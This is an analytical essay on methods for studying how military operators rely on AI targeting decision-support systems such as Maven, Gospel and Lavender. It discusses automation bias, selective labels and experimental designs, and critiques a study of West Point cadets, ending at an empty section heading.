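# How to study military operators' use of AI targeting tools, and what secrecy allows

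## AI targeting tools and the dispute over how they are used

AI targeting tools are computer programs that help armed forces find possible targets, gather intelligence about each one and rank them for attack. The United States runs such a program, the Maven Smart System, at all its combatant commands (the headquarters that direct its military operations), and used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Journalists report that Israel has used two others, the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. These programs are AI decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options for a person who decides. Some people expect officers to approve the recommendations with little scrutiny, while others expect the software to help them make better decisions.

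### From a possible target to a strike

A target can be almost anything that a force might act against. The definition in NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, covers areas, structures, objects, people and groups. The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and the assessment of its results. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the student guide of their targeting school, divide it into six phases:

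1. The commander sets the aim, for example to stop missile launches from a stretch of coast.
2. Analysts look for people, buildings or equipment whose loss would serve that aim, establish what each one is, and put some forward for approval. Such a proposal is a nomination.
3. Planners match weapons to each target and estimate the effects, including collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property.
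4. The commander approves targets and assigns forces to them.
5. Crews plan the mission, check the target again and attack.
6. Analysts assess what the strike did.

In practice, the phases loop back on each other and sometimes run at the same time, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI.

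Militaries use AI mostly in the second and third phases. Computer-vision models detect objects in drone and satellite video. Other software combines data, so that a radar track, an intercepted call and a photograph of the same place appear on one map. Some programs then score a building or a person by how closely the data match the pattern of a target, and some rank nominated targets or the weapons available for a strike. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) also lists the calculation of a weapon's likely effects, which is used to estimate collateral damage. These functions affect decisions in different ways. Detecting a vehicle in a video draws an analyst's attention to it, while ranking suggests which target or weapon to choose.

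Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it mistakes a bus for a target, it hits the bus, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how a force deploys the systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, and they found many cases in which the software seemed to diminish the human role.

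### The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The name "Maven" now refers both to the wider programme, which includes the computer-vision models, and to the Maven Smart System. Operators use this Palantir platform to view detections alongside other intelligence.

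The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pieced together how the platform works from official demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user selects a detected target on a map, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result, all in one program. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected its version to 179 data sources in 2024. The platform also contains a large language model that lets users ask questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. That model has been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors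 to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

The number of Maven users is uncertain. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a lower official figure of "over 50 thousand" in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May (Stanley, 2026). Defense One reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that by September his office was extending the system to logistics, supply chains and budgeting.

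Officials have confirmed that U.S. forces used AI in the Iran war, but have given few details. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools were doing in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name any system, as DefenseScoop noted in *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven, together with a second data platform, had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets". Evidence of Claude's role in the campaign still comes from press reports.

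Stanley's figure of 13,000 is Central Command's count of all the targets it struck in 38 days, as the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* makes clear. It does not show how many of them the software found, or how many it merely displayed. Stanley also claimed one reduction in time "from days into seconds" and another "from weeks to hours", the second for synchronising targeting across the region, but neither he nor Cooper explained how the reductions were measured.

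The most detailed public account of Maven in use is the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on anonymous officials' descriptions of the findings of a Pentagon internal inquiry in which they were involved. On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown walls and entrances separating the school from the base for almost a decade. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but logged them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. Staff fed the old entry into Maven, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken hours, but much of that work now took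 several minutes.

The officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it was unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

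This testimony is valuable, but it lists several causes (old data, haste, staff cuts, too much trust in the software) without comparing their importance. An outsider cannot tell from it whether the same staff, in the same hurry and with the same faulty database, would have struck the school without Maven. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November 2026, when Newsweek published O'Connor's (2026) review of the war, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

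### The Gospel and Lavender

Public knowledge of Israel's systems comes far more from journalists than from the government. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings and other infrastructure, while Lavender identifies people. NDTV also repeats a Guardian report that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets. Eyal Zamir, then director-general of the defence ministry, called AI a "complete game-changer", and the army described its tools under the heading of intelligence processing in a June 2024 press release. Most of what is known about how officers treated Lavender's output comes from soldiers who spoke to reporters.

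Operators of the two systems face different problems. A building stays where it is, so an analyst can compare the nomination with a recent photograph, though nobody did so in time at Minab. A photograph can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so the analyst has to infer it from phone records, contacts and movements, which may be the same data that produced the score.

### Who the operators are

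An operator is anyone who uses an AI targeting system's output in targeting. The Los Angeles Times lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews in the US process, and places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

Each of these people sees different information and answers a different question. An analyst sees a labelled object in a video and decides whether the label is right. A targeting officer combines imagery, intelligence and a choice of weapon into a nomination. The legal adviser who receives it assesses whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The commander sees a list and decides which targets are worth the munitions and the risk. If the analyst accepts a wrong label, it may reach the legal adviser as a fact in a file, with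 no indication that a program proposed it. Whether officers defer to the AI can therefore differ from role to role.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, for instance by nominating as a target a water tanker that the software labelled a missile launcher. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no warning. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the staff who counted on Maven to flag old intelligence made an error of omission.

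The worry is older than machine learning. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy intelligence officer, notes in an article for Georgia Tech (2026) that Vietnamese decoys often misled Igloo White, the computerised system that guided American bombing of supply lines in the Vietnam War. He also cites the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by a US cruiser with the advanced Aegis combat system. O'Connor cites the same shootdown as a case without "any AI to speak of", in which investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Automation bias is hard to diagnose from a single accident, even after several inquiries.

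Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is as good as or better than the alternative. People may turn against a program after watching it make one mistake, even when they would make more mistakes on their own. An analyst who has seen the software confuse a tractor with a tank might start dismissing the objects it marks without checking them. The analyst could then miss an enemy, or miss a playground that the software correctly flagged next to a barracks, and civilians could be killed.

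### What each side expects

Legal scholars have made the fullest case for alarm. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of these tools and argue that the software now helps identify, select and nominate targets. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to take precautions, including verifying the target. They argue that speed, cognitive bias and system error can undermine that check until the tools constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Blanchard and Bruun describe the human's role at that point as that of a "passive approver". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow.

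Feldstein gave no measured review time, and the strike totals are not enough to calculate one. A thousand targets in the first 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, and staff had prepared targets before the war began.

Officials answer that people remain in charge. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, told White, a reporter for the same outlet, that his command tests its AI tools before deployment and does not let computers order or carry out lethal action. Lindsay, a scholar, similarly argues that AI improves prediction but people still judge what to predict and how to act on the predictions, so their judgement matters more than before. He thinks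 lax Israeli rules of engagement probably explain more of the deaths in Gaza than automation bias does.

Cooper's assurance about who makes the final decision does little to address Dorsey and Bo's fear about how much thought goes into it, because an officer can have the final say and still approve everything. But a short review is not necessarily a poor one. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that before such software his analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is even roughly right, a shorter review could contain more analysis than the long one it replaced. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it infers this from the design of the interface and cites no measurement of anyone's judgement.

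Other researchers say that neither side has the evidence. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, since a force that does not assess its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether the tools make things better or worse. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing on the Iran campaign cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the staff, test facilities and procedures to verify its AI systems independently. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, criticises public discussion for relying on "mostly vague notions" of how militaries might apply the tools, although it wants the US military to use them more widely and repeats the Army's claim that 20 people with Maven did the work of 2,000.

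Outsiders can do little to fill the gap, because the tools run on classified networks. A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may then see it, usually on separate networks in guarded buildings, and anyone who passes it on risks prosecution. Maven's live screens show what US sensors can detect and whom US forces are watching, so a researcher without clearance has to work from staged demonstrations, testimony to Congress, leaks and missile strike sites. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reported that the US military introduced Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria in December 2017 and that even the number of strikes they aided there remains classified.

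## What it means for a tool to affect targeting decisions

A tool affects a targeting decision if people decide differently with it than they would have about the same case without it. Nobody can observe what they would have decided without it (the counterfactual), so even a researcher with every classified file on a strike would have to choose what to compare the strike with. The files on the Minab strike, for example, could not show the target list that staff would have drawn up without Maven.

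People who guess what would have happened without a tool can interpret the same event in opposite ways. Lindsay uses the 1988 airliner shootdown as a warning about automated systems, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat it as algorithm aversion. They say the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification.

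"Without the tool" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how many people would do the work by hand. The Army claims that 20 people with Maven did the work of 2,000. Compared with 20 people working by hand, Maven would have multiplied the number of targets, which means more strikes. But if the Army would otherwise have used 2,000 people, Maven's effect might have been to save 1,980 posts while leaving the number of targets about the same.

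Nobody can observe the same case decided both with and without a tool, so researchers compare large groups of similar cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) offers a good model from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person may go home on a signed promise to return or must deposit cash bail. For the study, court staff gave the judge an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation when the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld them otherwise. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so apart from the advice, the two groups differed only by chance. Across 1,891 first-arrest cases, the advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

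A targeting tool can have four effects, and each needs its own comparison:

- **On the judgement of one nomination.** A lawyer approves a target that she would have turned down, or the reverse.
- **On which nominations reach the operator.** The commander's list contains different buildings from the list that analysts would have compiled.
- **On the number and speed of decisions.** The staff get through 300 targets in a week instead of 60.
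- **On outcomes.** The force misidentifies more or fewer targets, and more or fewer civilians die.

A tool that improves one of these can make another worse, as the numbers below show.

### Judging one nomination

The simplest measure of reliance is the switching rate, which is the share of cases in which operators change their recorded judgement after seeing the tool's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues use it in their experiment with West Point cadets, who had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

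A high switching rate is good if the advice is right and dangerous if it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues therefore also sort the cases by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The cadets' reported rate of automation bias, 3.9 per cent, is 20 errors divided by all 516 counted trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right and automation bias was impossible. For trials with wrong advice alone, the rate estimated from the statistical model is 8.3 per cent, more than double the reported figure.

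The count of algorithm aversion has a similar problem. Someone who keeps an answer that the software agrees with has not rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 advised trials. If the advice was right at random half the time, it would contradict a friend-or-enemy answer in only about half of those. The reported total of 516 is close to all of them, which suggests that the agreeing trials stayed in. If so, the published aversion rate is too high.

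Switching designs also miss errors of omission, because people who receive no advice, as in the West Point experiment, have no chance to revise their answer.

In ordinary work, officers seldom write down a judgement before they see the software's output. Researchers who know which nominations were sound can instead measure the hit rate, which is the share of sound nominations the operator approves, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of mistaken nominations the operator approves. The share of approvals that are wrong is a separate measure, and it matters most to the people living near the targets.

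Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer approves 90 per cent of real targets and 10 per cent of mistaken ones. If 80 of 100 nominations are real, she approves 72 real targets and 2 mistaken ones, so under 3 per cent of her approvals are wrong. If only 20 are real, she approves 18 real targets and 8 mistaken ones, so 31 per cent are wrong. The difference comes entirely from the quality of the list, since her skill is the same in both cases.

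Someone must also decide how bad each kind of error is. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) weight the two kinds of error and add them. In targeting, these would be missed targets and wrongful strikes. A tool that prevents ten misses but causes two wrongful strikes is an improvement if each wrongful strike counts as fewer than five misses, and makes things worse if it counts as more. An air force and a human-rights organisation could accept the same data but disagree about whether the tool helped if they weighted the errors differently.

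### What approval rates and review times leave out

An officer who approves 90 per cent of an AI tool's nominations may be judging them well or rubber-stamping them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which, or how many of her approvals are wrong. If 90 of every 100 nominations are real targets and she approves exactly those, she makes no mistakes. If she approves 90 at random from the same list, about 9 of her approvals are wrong. If only 50 nominations are real, at least 40 of her 90 approvals are wrong, however long she thought about them.

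Knowing the tool's accuracy is still not enough to establish bias, because people often would have made the same decision without the advice. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70 per cent of the cases in which the judge did not see it, and in 75.5 per cent of those in which the judge did. The advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, but an observer who had only the second figure might conclude that the judge deferred to the algorithm three times out of four.

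For a targeting cell, the equivalent baseline would be how often the same officers approve comparable nominations from human analysts, or how often they agree with the tool's nominations when they review the evidence without seeing the tool's label or score. If they approve 90 per cent of nominations from both the analysts and the software, the software's approval rate is not evidence that they defer more to machines, though they may be reviewing all nominations carelessly.

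Review time has the same weakness. Twenty seconds is enough to reject a nomination whose coordinates fall on a hospital, but far too little to work out from phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these tools into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines the precautions that apply. It also matters what others checked beforehand, because a 20-second look might be the last of several checks by different people or the only one.

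The dispute over Lavender is partly about how the tool affected targeting decisions. Early reports said that its users had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a researcher who timed the reviewers would have missed the decision that mattered, which a commander had made earlier for thousands of cases at once.

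Review time is more useful when a researcher can compare it across cases. Officers who take 20 seconds over clear nominations and ten minutes over doubtful ones are probably reading them. If they take 20 seconds over everything, including nominations that later prove wrong, that is some evidence of rubber-stamping.

### Nominations that never reach the screen

All these measures start from a nomination that somebody saw. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the more serious failure can come earlier. He describes a commander who must approve or reject one highlighted building after the software has filtered out the other candidates. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the person can at least see the alternatives.

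His examples make the difference clearer. In 2003, crews of Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq trusted an automated threat classification over contrary human observations, which contributed to the shootdown of two friendly aircraft. The crews had the contrary evidence, so a researcher could have studied how they weighed it. In a more recent training exercise, Talbert played on the enemy side, which used an AI system to monitor hotel surveillance cameras. When a man in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head lowered, the system ranked that camera's feed below others with higher-confidence matches. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the man had left, and then recognised him by his uneven walk.

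Talbert offers this as an illustration, and one anecdote cannot show how often such things happen. Still, a study that records only how operators respond to displayed targets will miss whatever the software leaves out. Suppose 40 missile launchers are hidden in a valley, and the software displays 20 of them and no false ones. If an officer approves all 20, her hit rate is 100 per cent and her false-alarm rate is zero or undefined, but half the launchers are missing from the data. Her responses to the 20 also wouldn't reveal an undisplayed alternative that would have served the commander's aim with fewer people nearby.

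To study this effect, a researcher needs a record of what the system considered and dropped, or an independent search of the same area by people who have not seen its results. The researcher also needs to compare the tool fairly with human analysts, who also cut a long list to a short one before the commander sees it, and who get tired. Talbert treats the problem as an old institutional one that AI speeds up. He leaves open the empirical question of whether the software hides more good options than a tired analyst does.

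### More decisions in less time

A force can judge each target better and still carry out more wrong strikes. The figures below are invented and assume that the force strikes every target it approves.

| | Lists made by hand | Lists made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 60% (60 strikes) | 30% (300 strikes) |
| Wrong approvals | 10% (6 strikes) | 5% (15 strikes) |

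The officers in the second column reject more nominations and err half as often per approval, so by both measures their individual judgement has improved. Yet the force carries out 15 wrong strikes instead of 6, because nominations have risen, and the number of wrong strikes equals nominations times the approval rate times the share of approvals that are wrong. To keep wrong strikes at 6, the officers would have had to reduce the share of approvals that are wrong to 2 per cent.

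The force also hits 285 real targets instead of 54. Whether that justifies nine more wrong strikes depends on what hitting the extra targets achieved and on how many bystanders died in strikes on real targets. A study of the officers' judgement would count strikes on real targets as successes even if they killed bystanders.

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky build an argument on this possibility. They made it in the article *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War*, part of International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). A shorter version by Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, runs roughly as follows:

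1. International humanitarian law forbids some attacks and permits others. It does not oblige a force to attack every lawful target.
2. Forces therefore leave many lawful targets alone. They have moral, pragmatic or operational reasons for this, or they simply lack the capacity to attack them all.
3. Decision-support systems greatly increase the supply of targets. Shereshevsky's illustration is a human-led process that identifies 100 a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, which would be more than 18,000 a year.
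4. In a war of deep hostility, moral and pragmatic restraint weakens, so limited capacity is one of the few brakes left.
5. If AI releases that brake, destruction can grow far beyond what was previously possible, even if every strike is lawful.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises a different objection to speed and scale, which is that they can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. That would make the attacks themselves unlawful. Evidence about how officers review targets is directly relevant to this objection, whereas Shereshevsky and Shany's argument would hold even if every review were excellent.

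The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because a longer list produces more strikes only if difficulty finding targets was limiting the force. An air force short of bombs or aircraft cannot attack more targets from a list of 18,000 than from a list of 1,000, although it might choose better ones. Evidence that a force used to run out of approved targets before it ran out of weapons, and stopped doing so after it began using the software, would support the argument.

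Shereshevsky says his argument is theoretical rather than empirical. He also leaves open whether, in a bitter urban war, a force without these systems would have caused meaningfully less destruction, or would still have targeted widely, as far as human capacity allowed. Armies destroyed cities long before they had targeting software. Lindsay emphasizes lax rules of engagement in Gaza, but this is compatible with Shereshevsky's argument, since permissive rules and a fast supply of targets could reinforce each other.

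### Ground truth and selective labels

Any claim about errors depends on ground truth, meaning what the target was and who was harmed, established independently of the system and the operator. In war, people usually learn this for only some cases. If a commander rejects a nomination, nobody may ever find out whether the building held a weapons store, whereas if he approves it, an investigation might establish this, if there is one.

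Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A label is the true answer for a case, and here a human decision determines which cases get one. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a researcher wants P(Y | X), the probability that something is a real target given the recorded evidence X. The available cases instead yield P(Y | X, D = 1), the same probability given that a person had also decided to act. If officers are good at weeding out bad nominations, the second probability can be much higher than the first, so strike records alone could make a poor tool look accurate.

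In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for a definitive examination. The problem gets worse when the decision-maker knows something that was never recorded, a case that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines for judges. Similarly, if a commander rejected a target after an unrecorded phone call from a liaison officer, that target might look identical on paper to one he approved.

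The bail trial had the same problem. If a judge releases someone on a promise and that person commits a new crime, the court finds out. But if the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released on a promise, so the court can't tell whether the bail was needless.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment solves part of this. Because chance decided which cases came with advice, the share of people who would behave well if released should be the same in both groups. That share has two parts: people whom the judge released and who behaved well, and people on whom the judge imposed bail needlessly. Only the released people can be counted. But since the two parts must add up to the same total in both groups, any rise in well-behaved releases means an equal fall in needless bail:

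*needless bail with advice − needless bail without = well-behaved releases without advice − well-behaved releases with*

Each term is a share of all the cases in its group. The counts published by Imai and colleagues show the changes for new crimes. Without advice, 494 of 943 people (52.4 per cent) were released on a promise and committed no new crime. With advice, 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) had the same outcome. Needless bail must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. Wrongful releases fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also used only interim data, found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

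The method measures how much the algorithm changes the rate of needless bail, which is enough to tell whether the advice helps. It doesn't measure the rate itself, which could be 2 per cent of people or 20 per cent, with or without the algorithm.

### Why targeting is harder than bail

The same algebra would apply to targeting, but with the two decisions reversed. In bail cases, researchers can learn the truth when the judge releases someone. In targeting cases they can learn it, if at all, when the force strikes. If a force randomised which nominations came with the AI's recommendation and then established the truth about every strike, it could count wrong strikes directly. It could also calculate the change in missed targets, because any rise in real targets struck would mean an equal fall in real targets missed.

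This fails on the condition about every strike. Courts routinely record missed hearings and new charges, but a force may investigate only some strikes, perhaps those that drew complaints, and the explosion can destroy the evidence. That adds a second selection to the commander's decision. If investigators mostly look at suspicious cases, the error rate they find will be too high for strikes in general. If they mostly look where their own troops can go, it could be too high or too low. Whether a dead man belonged to an armed group can also remain in dispute, unlike whether a defendant missed a court date.

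The trial's other assumptions would also be less plausible for targeting. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision, which is plausible because the arrested person does not know whether the judge saw it. A person under surveillance does not know whether the officer saw the tool's advice either, but an enemy can learn over months what the software looks for and start to place decoys, which changes the cases in both groups. They also assume that advice in one case does not influence the judge in the next, and they used only first arrests to make this more credible. A targeting officer who sees the tool's recommendations all morning will probably be influenced by them in the cases where it is switched off. Cases can also affect each other directly, because a strike on one house changes who is in the house next door.

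Commanders and lawyers might also resist withholding advice at random. They will not want to switch the tool off for half the cases if they believe it catches mistakes, and they should not be using it on the other half if they believe it causes mistakes. A trial is easiest to defend while people are unsure which is true, or in an exercise where nobody gets hurt.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial solution that uses differences between decision-makers. A case that goes unlabelled under a strict judge might have been labelled under a lenient one. The same could hold for cautious and permissive commanders if similar nominations reached them more or less by chance. In practice, a force is likely to assign targets by region and importance, so the permissive commander may simply have easier cases.

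The largest difference is where the cases come from. Police in Dane County arrest people whether or not the judge later sees a score, so the same cases arise either way. Many of the targets an AI nominates would never have come up for review without it. Hiding the software's recommendation on half of them could show how it sways the officer who reviews them, but not which targets the software added to the list or left off it, or how many strikes followed. To measure those effects, a force would have to use the whole system in some units, areas or weeks and withhold it in others, then compare everything struck and everyone killed. Without such a trial, a researcher would have to look for similar contrasts in real system logs and strike records.

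## Experiments with simulated targeting decisions

In a simulation nobody gets hurt, so researchers can withhold a tool's advice at random or make it wrong on purpose. Half the officers in an experiment, chosen by lottery, might receive a target file under the name of an AI system, and the other half the same file under the name of a human analyst. As in the bail trial, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any gap in approval rates larger than chance would explain must come from the name on the file. The researchers also know the right answer to every case, including those the officers reject, so selective labels are no longer a problem.

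The cheapest design is a written scenario, in which participants read about a possible strike and say whether they would approve it, or how far they would trust the software. Researchers can reach thousands of officers this way and change one detail at a time, such as the number of civilians likely to die. But participants are predicting what they would do, and they are given facts that a real operator would have to look for.

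In a judge-then-advice task, participants record an answer, see a recommendation and then keep or change their answer. The first answer is the closest available evidence of what each person would have decided without help. But participants may defend their first answer, whereas an operator who sees the software's label first has none to defend.

A replica shows the cases on an imitation of a real system's screen. It can capture the effects of layout, such as a confidence score in large type or a prominent "approve" button, but only if it closely reproduces the real system and how people work with it. Researchers can combine these designs, for example by presenting written cases on a replica screen.

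### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets a task in which they made a judgment and then received advice. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at the academy emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course points for taking part. The 236 who finished took a median of 12 minutes.

The civilians in the comparison came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, using representative samples from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and samples of city dwellers from China and Russia. Complete beginners leaned slightly towards rejecting AI advice, people who knew a little about AI followed it too readily, and the effect levelled off among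 those who knew most. For the comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Every participant had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten scored rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. Five of the scored rounds were easier, with enough of the aircraft visible to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely covered.

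The experiment randomly assigned each round to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, participants gave an answer and then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was either right or wrong, and the adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. In the ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them and went on to the next aircraft.

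Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the counted trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The gap is less certain than the paper's first test suggests, because that test treats all trials as independent although each person contributed several. It gives a probability below 0.1 per cent that such a gap would arise by chance, while a regression that allows for repeated answers from the same person gives about 1 per cent. The regression estimates that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were between 19 and 81 per cent lower than the civilians'.

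The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. They did so about as often with an AI adviser (6.5 per cent) as with a human one (6.1 per cent). Among the young civilians, neither the description nor the type of adviser had a significant effect. What the paper counts as automation bias may therefore be mostly an ordinary willingness to accept a second opinion, whether from a person or an AI.

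Kahn and colleagues set the advice to be right half the time under both descriptions, so the cadets gained no accuracy by listening more to the "well-tested" adviser. The researchers interpret the cadets' reaction as well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were relying on a claim about testing, which is a good habit only if their army's claims about testing are true.

The other main result is that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than automation bias. The civilian total, like the cadet total, suggests that this count includes trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, 702 people would produce 1,560 AI-advised trials, close to the published total of 1,592.

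The error could be large. Cadets should have received right advice in about 258 of their 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 of these, or 89 per cent, as rejections. Most of them must have been trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds, the AI agreed with them in about 199 of these trials. In the other 59, they rejected its advice about 30 times, or half the time. If their first answers were right 85 per cent of the time, the real rejection rate falls to a quarter, and at 70 per cent it rises above 60 per cent. The published totals therefore cannot show how averse the cadets were, or whether civilians were equally averse, but a recount that left out the trials where the AI agreed would show both.

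### Did military training make the difference?

The experiment randomized the advice each person saw but not who went to West Point, so any other difference between the two groups could have produced the gap.

The two groups answered three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and that the cadets' training is the more important difference. The first point applies to people's ability to recognise an aircraft, but not to their readiness to accept an AI's identification of it. Yet the researchers attribute part of the cadets' higher scores for knowledge and experience of AI to greater exposure since 2022.

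The cadets were all training for one army, whereas the civilians came from nine countries, with an average of 78 people from each. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, where guessing would have scored 50. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and someone who clicks at random will sometimes switch to a wrong answer by accident. The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. It would be useful to check how often people abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, because that would mostly reflect carelessness.

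Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives this explanation little support. Neither people's knowledge and experience of AI nor their trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. If familiarity with AI had protected the cadets, participants with more of it should have done noticeably better.

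A fairer comparison would test cadets against American students of the same age, in the same month and with a similar reward. West Point could also test the training itself by randomly assigning cadets to do the experiment before or after a course on AI. There is fairly good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than these civilians, but very little evidence about why.

### A replica of a system in use

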